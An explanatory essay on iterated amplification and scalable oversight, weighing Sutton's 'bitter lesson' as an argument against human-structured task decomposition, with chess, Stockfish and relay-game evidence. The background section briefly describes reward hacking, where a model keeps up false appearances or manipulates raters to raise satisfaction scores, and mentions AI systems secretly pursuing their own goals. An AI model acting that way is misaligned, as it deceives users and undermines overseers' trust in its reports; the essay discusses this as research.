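# The bitter lesson as an argument against human-structured decomposition in AI training

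## Background: training on tasks that people cannot judge directly

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed iterated amplification as a safety technique for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to do or check. A person splits a task into easier parts, copies of the current model do the parts, and the next model learns from the combined result. A continuing doubt about this method comes from Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

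### Where a training signal comes from

Training a model requires a training signal, such as labels, demonstrations or rewards, that defines what counts as better. Theoretical work on machine learning usually takes this signal for granted, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice it has to come from somewhere.

For some tasks, a short program can supply the training signal, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. For other tasks, people can supply it by labelling photographs, steering a robot by remote control to show it what to do, or watching a car drive and judging how well it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a further group of tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy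 or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in everything relevant to such a task, so nobody can demonstrate the right answer or reliably recognise it.

Waiting for real outcomes can make training very slow. A model could learn to choose between two designs for a city's transit system from how past designs turned out, but each new data point would take about ten years to arrive. The usual alternative is to train on something people can measure now, such as how satisfied users say they are. But a model under strong pressure to raise reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model scores well on the measure without doing what the measure stands for.

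Developers have become very good at training models on tasks that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1*, a Chinese language model from 2025, learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with rewards based on simple rules. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), open-ended tasks remain harder because several answers may be valid and the standard for judging them depends on context.

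*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a slightly different distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if experts can verify success and agree on it, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for success. Fuzziness alone does little harm. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people judge such pictures well and can train a model on their judgements. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. If a model is trained on human approval for these tasks, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers miss.

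Bowkis and colleagues identify two options. Developers can train a model on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they can improve the training signal on the hard task itself, for instance by breaking it into subtasks that people find easier to judge. Methods for improving the signal are called scalable oversight, and iterated amplification is one of them. These methods are still at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

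### The amplification loop

In symbols, the method repeats one line:

X(t+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X(t)))

Here X(t) is the model after t rounds of training, H is a human expert, and Amplify^H(X(t)) is H working with several copies of X(t). In the amplification step, H receives a question, asks a copy of the model a smaller question that would help, and repeats this until ready to answer the original question. In the distillation step, a model learns to produce the answers of this slower process directly. The result is X(t+1), which assists H in the next round.

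Human time is expensive, so the 2018 design includes a second model, H', the human-predictor. It learns to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing the subquestions and combining the answers. Since H' never has to solve a whole question by itself, Christiano and colleagues expected it to need far less data than a model that learned the full task from human examples. In their design four processes run side by side:

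1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system stores a transcript of each: the question Q, the subquestions and subanswers Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, and the final answer A. The number of subquestions, k, is fixed in advance.
2. H' trains on these transcripts until it can predict what H would ask and how H would answer.
3. H' takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
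4. X trains on the pairs (Q, A) that come out.

Training in this design is continuous, although the formula makes the rounds look separate. H' also has to keep learning, because the subanswers it receives change as X improves.

At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions a person can manage alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to help answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the range of questions grows. When X is good enough, H can also ask it to suggest the subquestions.

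The scheme assumes only that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. It can work even if it is inefficient, because X can still learn from the result when ten copies together do only ten per cent better than one.

The amplification loop has no external measure of success. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved through a similar cycle of search and imitation, but the rules of Go determined who had won. In amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and weighs the replies, including H's value judgements, so the loop needs a person or a model that imitates one.

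The human's way of splitting the task is used only to produce the training data. The finished model answers in one go, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it might reach its answers quite differently, including by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

### One round on an everyday question

Suppose the question is whether a woman who often feels tired should take iron supplements, an example from *The spectrum* (2022) by Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break reasoning into parts. Suppose also that X(t) can answer simple questions about a scientific study but gives unreliable advice when asked directly for a recommendation.

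H starts by asking one copy of the model which studies tested iron supplements on people like this woman, and it names three. H then asks a fresh copy whether the first study assigned its treatments at random, asks another whether that study had serious flaws, and does the same for the other two studies. Each copy sees only its own question. Suppose one study had no control group, so H discards it, and the other two found a benefit only in people whose iron was low to begin with. H then writes the final answer, which is that the woman should get a blood test first and take the supplement if her iron is low.

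H' learns from the transcript of this work to handle such a question by finding the relevant studies, checking their quality and dropping the weak ones. It can then do the same for thousands of other questions, such as those about vitamin D or back pain. X trains only on the questions and final answers. If training goes well, X(t+1) can give the advice about iron immediately, and about as well as H and the helpers did. In the next round, H can take on a bigger task, such as planning the woman's diet for a year, with the iron question as one of its parts.

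### HCH and factored cognition

If the rounds went on forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a finite version, in which a person with a problem may call on copies of themselves, and those copies on others, up to a total of n calls. HCH is the case with no limit on n. Nobody can build it, because training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, as Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Researchers can use HCH in theoretical work to ask what such a tree of people could solve, and whether anyone should trust it, without worrying about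 how training works.

Factored cognition is the idea that sophisticated reasoning can be broken down into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates this with a person who has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate to a hundred very fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes of its own. If every copy also has a hundred helpers, the second layer contains ten thousand. Such a team might answer some questions that one person couldn't answer in fifteen minutes, such as one about an unfamiliar field of physics. Other questions might remain unanswerable however many layers are added. Amplification, a method of training models, depends on factored cognition working for the tasks that matter.

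These schemes use human-structured decomposition, meaning that people wrote or demonstrated the way tasks are split, or at least have to be able to follow it. A model could instead find its own way of splitting tasks during training, which would be learned decomposition.

### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final result, however it got there. In the iron example, that would mean waiting to see whether the woman felt better. Process supervision rewards the individual steps, so a reviewer would ask whether it made sense to look for those studies and to discard the one without a control group. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that process supervision depends on human understanding, because people cannot identify good steps in a task they do not understand.

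*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process and outcome supervision formally. For a solution in n steps, process supervision gives the learner a separate reward for each step, r1, r2, …, rn, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum, which is the value of the outcome. Safety researchers usually mean something stricter by process supervision, where an overseer approves a step because it looks like the right thing to do, and the step's later results do not affect the reward.

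Ought uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trusting a process. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Ought also expected most real systems to combine process and outcome supervision. Amplification in its original form is close to pure process supervision, since H decides how to split a question and combine the answers but never learns how the advice turned out.

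### Why the method has to be competitive

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since, as Christiano remarks in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. But if safe training produces much weaker systems or costs far more, the most capable systems will come from whoever is willing to run the largest risk. A cautious company may lose its customers to a less cautious competitor, and a cautious country may be overtaken. Governments could try to prevent this through regulation and international agreements. Christiano expects societies to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but the larger the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it.

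A safer method's competitiveness penalty is the extra computation it needs, or the performance it loses, compared with the best alternative. Christiano aims for a penalty that shrinks towards zero, as a share of total resources, when systems become more powerful. Suppose safe training adds a fixed ten units of computation. That is an extra tenth for a system that needs a hundred units to train. For one that needs ten thousand, it is an extra thousandth, and hardly anyone would skip it to save money. If a method instead doubles the computation every system needs, its relative penalty stays the same as systems grow.

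Hubinger separates the cost of training a system from the quality of the result. A method has training competitiveness if a group with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, makes a similar distinction between cost and performance and adds date as a third criterion, since a method that is ready years after competing methods may come too late to matter.

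Amplification could fall short on either cost or performance. Training might need more human demonstrations, or more runs of the model, than anyone will pay for. Even if training is cheap, the finished system could perform poorly, because it is trained to imitate HCH, a tree of people passing each other small questions, and HCH may have limits. Hubinger gives the example of flashes of insight. If hard problems require them and the tree cannot reproduce them, a model that imitates the tree will not solve those problems. This worry goes away if a suitable person can always break a hard task into easier ones.

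The bitter lesson bears on both kinds of competitiveness. Amplification requires people to decide how to divide a task, or at least to understand how it is divided, while a rival method can reward good results and let the model work out how to achieve them. It is unclear whether amplification can stay close enough to its rivals to be worth using as computation grows, or whether the human role will hold it back too much.

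## What the bitter lesson claims

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are in the end the most effective, by a large margin. He based this on four historical observations:

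1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Search means trying many possibilities and comparing where they lead, and learning means adjusting a system from data or experience. Sutton singles out these two because they seem able to use any amount of computation. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers wanted a different approach to win.

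### The four cases

Sutton's first case is computer chess. Many early programs contained rules about what kind of move to make in what kind of position. Sutton (2001) had already explained in *Verification, The Key to AI* that there were too many kinds of position, the rules interfered with each other unexpectedly, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched through huge numbers of possible moves overtook them, and in 1997 one of these, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

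Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, but Sutton judged that all this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search effectively at scale. The Go programs also learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves.

In the 1970s, DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others won using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.

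Computer vision is the last case. Early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Deep neural networks have replaced these programs. According to Sutton, the networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few kinds of invariance, such as giving the same answer when an object moves.

Sutton's chess example relied more on human knowledge than he suggests. As the writer Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a pawn, if that pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.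 Nielsen therefore calls the program a hybrid.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, fits the lesson much better. But Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten such a program built in 1997. Sutton says "ultimately" without giving a date, and someone choosing a method for the next five years may still do best with a hybrid.

### The falling cost of computation

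Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Yet most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. As computation grows, methods that can use it improve, while hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a method and make the extra computation harder to use.

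Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much computation had mattered in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the rating system for chess players. In Go the gain was 246 points. Chess programs' computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, which corresponds to about 34 of the 37.6 Elo points they gained per year on average. Computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in performance in chess, and between 49 and 94 per cent across the five fields.

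These figures are correlations, and chess algorithms improved over the same decades, so better algorithms may explain some of the gains. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess algorithm could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

Their results also show how much the lesson depends on cheap computation. Each further gain of the same size took ten times as much computing power as the one before, which people can afford only if prices keep falling or they are willing to spend more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised this problem in *A Better Lesson*, within a week of Sutton's essay. He wrote that, by some reports, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen was more hopeful, and guessed that computation per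 dollar might still increase a millionfold or more over the next few decades.

### Building in only the means of discovery

Sutton also advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or other agents and building those into machines, because he thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He thinks they should build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can find and capture this complexity. He wants systems that can make discoveries as people do, instead of containing what people have already discovered.

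This advice allows breaking problems into parts. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (Hu, 2026), a Chinese news report, covered a speech in which Sutton presented OaK, short for "options and knowledge", a design for an agent that would keep setting itself subproblems and learning skills to solve them. Sutton wanted to leave defining the subproblems entirely to the agent. He said nobody can build such an agent yet, but the design suggests that he objects to people choosing the parts, as they do in the original form of amplification.

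### Three readings

Some people take the essay to mean that scale alone is enough. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) disputes this, describing it as a popular belief that grew out of the essay, possibly through misinterpretation. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, calls it the "hard" reading and doubts that many researchers who work on language are seriously committed to it.

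Sutton isn't committed to it either. In May 2026 he condensed the lesson into 26 words. He gave the gist from memory in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them, as it often has, and should focus on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that the field still needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale.

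Chess also provides evidence against the hard reading. A blog post, *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, compares two chess programs. Leela used a large neural network and learned by playing on an enormous scale. Stockfish searched very efficiently but was limited by its programmers' ideas about how to judge a position. Stockfish overtook Leela after its team trained a neural network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model and added it to the search. The post presents this as a limit to the bitter lesson, and it does count against the idea that the biggest model wins. But Stockfish improved because learned judgement replaced human judgement, which is what Sutton would have recommended.

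A milder reading is that human knowledge helps at first and later becomes a limit. This is close to what Rogers calls the "soft" reading, on which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) formally models part of this idea. In the model, conceptual knowledge makes up for a shortage of data. Its value rises at first as data accumulate, then falls, and vanishes when data are abundant. Sutton makes the stronger claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a field back, rather than just losing its value.

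The difference matters for iterated amplification. If human knowledge only loses its value, splitting tasks the way humans do is at worst wasted effort. But if that knowledge holds systems back, the competitiveness penalty could grow with computation.

The lesson can also be read as a claim about how researchers spend their time. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, and told Sequoia Capital that they "should be friends". But "time spent on one is time not spent on the other," he writes, and he adds that people become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that a project could always start with human knowledge and scale up afterwards, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.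 On this reading, a research group could fall behind even if the knowledge it built in did no technical harm.

### Built-in symmetry as a counterexample

Some of the clearest evidence against Sutton concerns symmetry, which is on his list of things to leave out. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained neural networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it and the energy stays the same. Engineers can build this symmetry into a network's structure or let the network learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared a network without built-in symmetry to three designs that used it to different degrees, training them on a set of 34 million molecules.

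In all four designs the error L fell with the amount of training computation C roughly according to a power law:

L(C) = F · C^(−γ)

Many researchers believe that a network's design affects only F. If so, built-in knowledge reduces the error by a constant factor, and a network without it can catch up by using a fixed multiple of the computation. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the design also changed the exponent γ, which was larger for networks with more symmetry built in. The advantage of the built-in knowledge therefore grows as computation increases. For example, a thousand times more computation would cut the error to about a quarter with a hypothetical exponent of 0.2, and to about an eighth with an exponent of 0.3.

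This is a counterexample to the claim that built-in knowledge always becomes a limit, at least over the range Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested. That range was modest because every model had to fit in the memory of a single graphics processor. They also cite contrary results, including a study in which networks without built-in symmetry did as well as those with it, given enough computation and extra training examples made by transforming the originals.

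The symmetry in these experiments is also an exact fact of physics. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nobody has an exact theory of how to split a hard question into easier ones, so the molecular results give little support for building in a method of doing so.

### What people still choose

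Brooks's main objection is that human ingenuity is still essential but has moved elsewhere. Engineers designed convolutional networks so that the networks would not have to learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks estimated that learning this from data would require many times more computation. A network can fail badly when engineers leave something out. He gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had no reliable way of working out an object's real colour from the pixels.

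A much larger training set could fix this, but people would have to assemble it and put what they know into the labels. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand" because it only moves the human work into preparing the data. People also still choose the network's architecture and how it trains. He wants comparisons of methods to count everything each method uses, including human ingenuity, computation and energy.

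Brooks is right that all of these systems needed human design to succeed. But Sutton's essay already mentioned convolution, and people have to invent his meta-methods too. The remaining dispute is over which human contributions continue to help as computation grows.

Choosing the task seems to be one of them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with the bitter lesson but distinguishes knowledge of a field from specialisation in it. As systems scale, people need to know less about proteins to build one that predicts how proteins fold, but the system still benefits from focusing on proteins.

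### Language models and whose knowledge counts

Sutton describes researchers who build their own understanding of a field into a system. Rogers says this leaves a loophole, because researchers can build in almost none of their own knowledge and still train the system on a vast amount of text that other people wrote. In Rogers's view, large language models work because of the scale of this human data as well as the scale of computation.

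Rogers argues that chess and Go are misleading examples here. A game-playing program can generate as much data as it likes, choose which positions to learn from and rely on every game being equally informative. Text has to come from people, and its quality varies with their motives. Text generated by another model still depends on people, since that model also learned from them. Developers even select training data to raise scores on particular tests, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Rogers concludes that a model can't avoid depending on human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it has to represent. The argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where reasoning models can learn from checked answers.

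Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but the internet is finite, so their reliance on human text will eventually hold them back. In his interview with Patel, he said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and scale further. If they do, language models will be another example of a method built on human knowledge losing out.

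Patel suggested that this kind of learning could start from a language model. A model trained on a great deal of text gets some answers right from the beginning and can then improve by trial and error, as models have done in mathematics. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical operations but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, another reply to Sutton, argues that learning from human text saves a very large amount of computation, and that giving it up would be a little like running evolution again.

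Sutton's expectation is still a forecast, and he now has a stake in it. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton had left his company, Keen, to build AI that learns in real time.

Sutton doesn't regard the lesson as a permanent law. Patel asked him whether hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again once AI systems could do research themselves, since the number of such researchers would grow with computation. Sutton doubted that this would beat learning from experience, but he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it might not apply to the next seventy years.

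### How the four cases kept score

In all four of Sutton's cases, a computer could also score success easily, without a person judging the individual steps. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won. A program can compare a speech recogniser's output with a written transcript, and an image classifier's output with a set of labels. People had to write the transcripts and labels, but a computer could then use them to score any number of attempts by any method.

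This left the systems free to find methods that people would not have suggested. Sutton, who plays chess, was impressed by how AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage in position. The program learned those sacrifices because they led to wins, without anyone having to approve of them.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* contrasts the fields Sutton discusses with ordinary companies, which often struggle to say what they are trying to achieve and whose staff learn to game company targets. Gaming does little harm in chess because the rules are airtight. Katherine Bailey similarly observed in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a reply to Sutton and Brooks, that the metric and the real goal coincide in computer vision and speech recognition, but may not when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence". The newsletter Dynamically Typed quotes this passage in *A Turing Award for deep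 learning*.

Success was easy to measure in all four cases, but Sutton's essay doesn't state this as a condition of the lesson, and the cases can't show what happens when success is hard to measure. Sutton came closer to stating a condition in 2001, when he proposed that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. If people have to do the checking, he argued, the system can never grow beyond what they can monitor and understand. Tasks such as setting economic policy have no easy and reliable check, so the four cases leave open whether the lesson extends to the oversight of AI systems that do such work.

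## The argument against human-structured decomposition, premise by premise

Applied to iterated amplification, the bitter lesson becomes an argument with five premises:

1. As computation grows, general methods overtake methods whose built-in human knowledge limits them.
2. Amplification builds in human knowledge of how to split tasks and combine answers.
3. That knowledge limits what the trained system can do.
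4. For the tasks that matter, a rival method exists that does not have this limit.
5. Developers adopt whichever method produces the stronger system.

The conclusion is that amplification loses out to the rival.

The history of AI supports premise 1, but only as a tendency with exceptions, such as networks with built-in symmetry. So premise 3 needs its own evidence. Premises 4 and 5 matter because a limited method can still be the best choice if every alternative is limited too, or if developers have some other reason to prefer it.

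Each of the three main replies challenges a different premise. If amplification itself scales with computation, premise 3 is in doubt. If the lesson is about capability and not oversight, premise 1 doesn't cover this case. If a model can learn how to split tasks, premise 2 is no longer true.

### How badly amplification could lose

Let A(C) be the performance of a system trained by amplification with an amount of computation C, and let R(C) be the performance of the rival with the same computation. "Loses out" could then mean three things:

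- Weak conclusion: amplification is slower. The rival is ahead at first, but the gap R(C) − A(C) shrinks towards zero as C grows.
- Middle conclusion: amplification is always behind. A(C) keeps rising, but the gap never closes.
- Strong conclusion: some abilities are out of reach. A(C) levels off, and R(C) rises past that level.

In chess, a program could reach the world champion's level a year late, stay 90 rating points behind its rival forever, or never learn to play a certain kind of sacrifice however long it trains.

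A government might persuade companies to accept a delay, but persuading them to accept a permanent gap would be harder, because every company could gain at any time by switching to the rival method. If the strong conclusion is true, and the missing ability is something like designing new medicines, insisting on amplification means going without those medicines.

The conclusions also need different evidence. Sutton's cases show hand-built methods falling behind, which supports the middle conclusion at most. The strong conclusion requires evidence of a task that no tree of people, however large, could do. Hard problems would be an example if they depend on the flashes of insight Hubinger describes.

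### Where human structure enters

Human structure enters amplification in four places. One is the splitting strategy. In the iron example, H asked whether each study had assigned its treatments at random, a question medical researchers learned to ask over many years. The human-predictor H' then learns to produce the same question.

Another is recombination, where H decides what answer follows from the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues note that this usually involves value judgements as well as facts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the result, Â, as the user's guess at the correct answer A. The next system trains on Â because nobody has A.

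Developers also choose the training questions. This hardly counts against amplification in particular, since people must choose the tasks for a rival method too.

Finally, people have to understand the parts. H can only ask subquestions that H can think of and put into words, and can only use answers that H understands. Suppose an unnamed pattern across twenty blood measurements predicts who will benefit from iron. A model that learned from patients' results might find this pattern. H would never ask about it, and might not know how to use it if a helper mentioned it.

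Developers could hand some of this over to the model. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* mentions training systems to find good subquestions and combine the answers. The need for people to follow the parts is harder to remove, because people oversee the work by following them. The value judgements also differ from the rules in an old chess program, because they express what people want from the system, and a rival method would need that information too. Premise 2 is therefore true of amplification in its original form, but only some of the human structure is the kind of knowledge Sutton warns about.

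### A worked example from chess

A chess program looks ahead by search, and it needs some way to score the positions it reaches. For a long time programs did this by adding up points for concepts that human players use. In simplified form:

score = w1 · material + w2 · king safety + w3 · mobility + …

Material is the value of the pieces on the board, king safety is how well the king is protected, and mobility is how freely the pieces can move. The weights w1, w2 and so on determine how much each concept counts.

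Stockfish, a free program built by volunteers, used a very refined version of this approach. Experts wrote the concepts by hand, and the volunteers tuned them by having versions of the program play each other. On 6 August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could score positions instead. The network takes basic facts about a position as input, and it learned from millions of positions scored by searches of moderate depth. Engineers call it an "efficiently updatable" network, or NNUE, because a typical move changes only a few of its inputs and the program recalculates only the affected parts.

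Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the handcrafted scoring. The network gained 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games and 89.5 over 40,000. In the larger test it won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, taking about 63 per cent of the available points. The new version examined only half as many positions per second, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but its better evaluation of each position more than made up for the reduced search.

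The first official version with the network, Stockfish 12, came out the next month. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* attributes most of the engine's gain over Stockfish 11 to the network. For Stockfish 13, released in February 2021, the Stockfish team retrained the network on billions of positions instead of millions. That version gained at least another 35 Elo points, partly from faster code and a better search.

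The developers kept the handcrafted scoring in the program but stopped working on it. They hoped its ideas might still improve the network or the search. After five releases this had not happened, and in July 2023 they deleted it, removing about a quarter of the code. In a note reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they wrote that it was probably the best of its class but had become "unimportant for the engine's strength". Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, describes it as about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. The first official release without it was Stockfish 16.1, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to February 2024.

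This seems to support the middle conclusion, since the gap grew from about 90 points to about 250. But the developers had frozen the handcrafted scoring while they improved the network, so nobody knows how much the same effort would have improved the handcrafted scoring. The example doesn't support the strong conclusion, because Stockfish already played far better than any human before it had a network.

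The developers also kept the search, and the search is a form of decomposition that people wrote. To find the value V of a position p, the program considers each legal move m, finds the value of the position p_m that the move leads to, and takes the best:

V(p) = max over m of [ −V(p_m) ]

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. The program skips moves that cannot change the result and continues until it reaches positions that it scores directly. The network replaced human concepts only in that scoring.

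Amplification divides the work in a similar way. It already leaves answering the small questions to learning, and it has people split the questions and combine the answers. Stockfish discarded human knowledge in the first part but kept a human-designed procedure for splitting and combining.

That comparison favours amplification, but in chess, unlike in other subjects, the rules guarantee that the split is correct. If the program has the true value of every position it could move to, the best of those values is the true value of the current position. Nobody has a rule like this for economic policy. H may forget a subquestion that matters, or give too much weight to one that doesn't, and then the final answer can be wrong even if every subanswer is correct.

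Some human-designed structure returned in Stockfish 18, when the developers gave the network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The network learns how much each threat matters. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17, although the new version also has a better search. Stockfish's training methods can now use over 100 billion positions scored by Leela, the rival program that relied on a large network.

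### Why human splitting might limit the system

The argument depends most on premise 3. We should expect some limit because each new model trains on Â, so more computation within a round brings its answers closer to Â and not necessarily to the correct answer A. If H always overlooks the same consideration, a better-trained model will learn to omit it more reliably. Answers improve from round to round only if better helpers allow H to produce a better Â. Amplification therefore depends on people continuing to find useful ways to split harder and harder questions.

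John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at decomposing problems. He warned that his account of his intuitions was deliberately one-sided and that his considered view was more charitable. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would expect it to fail.

His main experimental evidence was a relay game that Ought ran from September to November 2018. Players worked on programming puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. In all, 103 programmers volunteered and spent 48 hours on 40 problems, of which they solved four.

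In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one problem and made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because ten minutes was too short for anyone to find it. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone.

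Ought's own account was more mixed. On one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, they came within about a hundred-millionth of it. Many of the 40 problems received little attention, and only 25 had relays of more than five people. Ought did not carefully compare the relay with people working alone. It concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay, and thought they might improve with practice.

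The game also differed from amplification in an important way. Players worked one after another on the whole problem, and could spend all ten of their minutes catching up. In amplification, a helper gets a separate small question and doesn't need to know what it is for. One player later recalled making the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took about ten minutes and did not require understanding the full problem. Good splits did help, but the players often failed to find them.

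Wentworth thinks this is the basic difficulty. Production lines and competitive markets show that people can divide some work very well, but he believes that good ways of dividing a new problem are rare and hard to find. An engineer who agreed with him gave an example from designing complex devices. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the software, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared once someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could do work that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not, because the ten constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping knowledge of the whole design.

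Wentworth also argues that people can't delegate recognising a good answer. Suppose a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner with legal training would write alone. The owner can't easily tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, and if they ask another expert to choose, they have to decide whether to trust that expert. In a large tree of helpers, if each person passes on whatever sounds most urgent or convincing, the answer that reaches the top may have been selected for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

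He accepts that many problems split well, and is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. But a large task contains many subproblems, and even one that people can't split may ruin the whole task.

If Wentworth is right, there is a case for the strong conclusion, but for a different reason than Sutton's. Sutton's argument is about what happens to human knowledge as computation grows, whereas Wentworth thinks people never knew enough about how to split problems, and that more copies of a poor splitter won't help much.

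### Replies to Wentworth

One reply is that groups obviously outperform individuals. The evidence offered is that, among startups that went through the investor Y Combinator, value at sale rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and almost all those that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 people. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that a hundred people working for a month put in a hundred times as many hours as one person. Amplification depends on whether a group can succeed when each member does only a small piece of the work.

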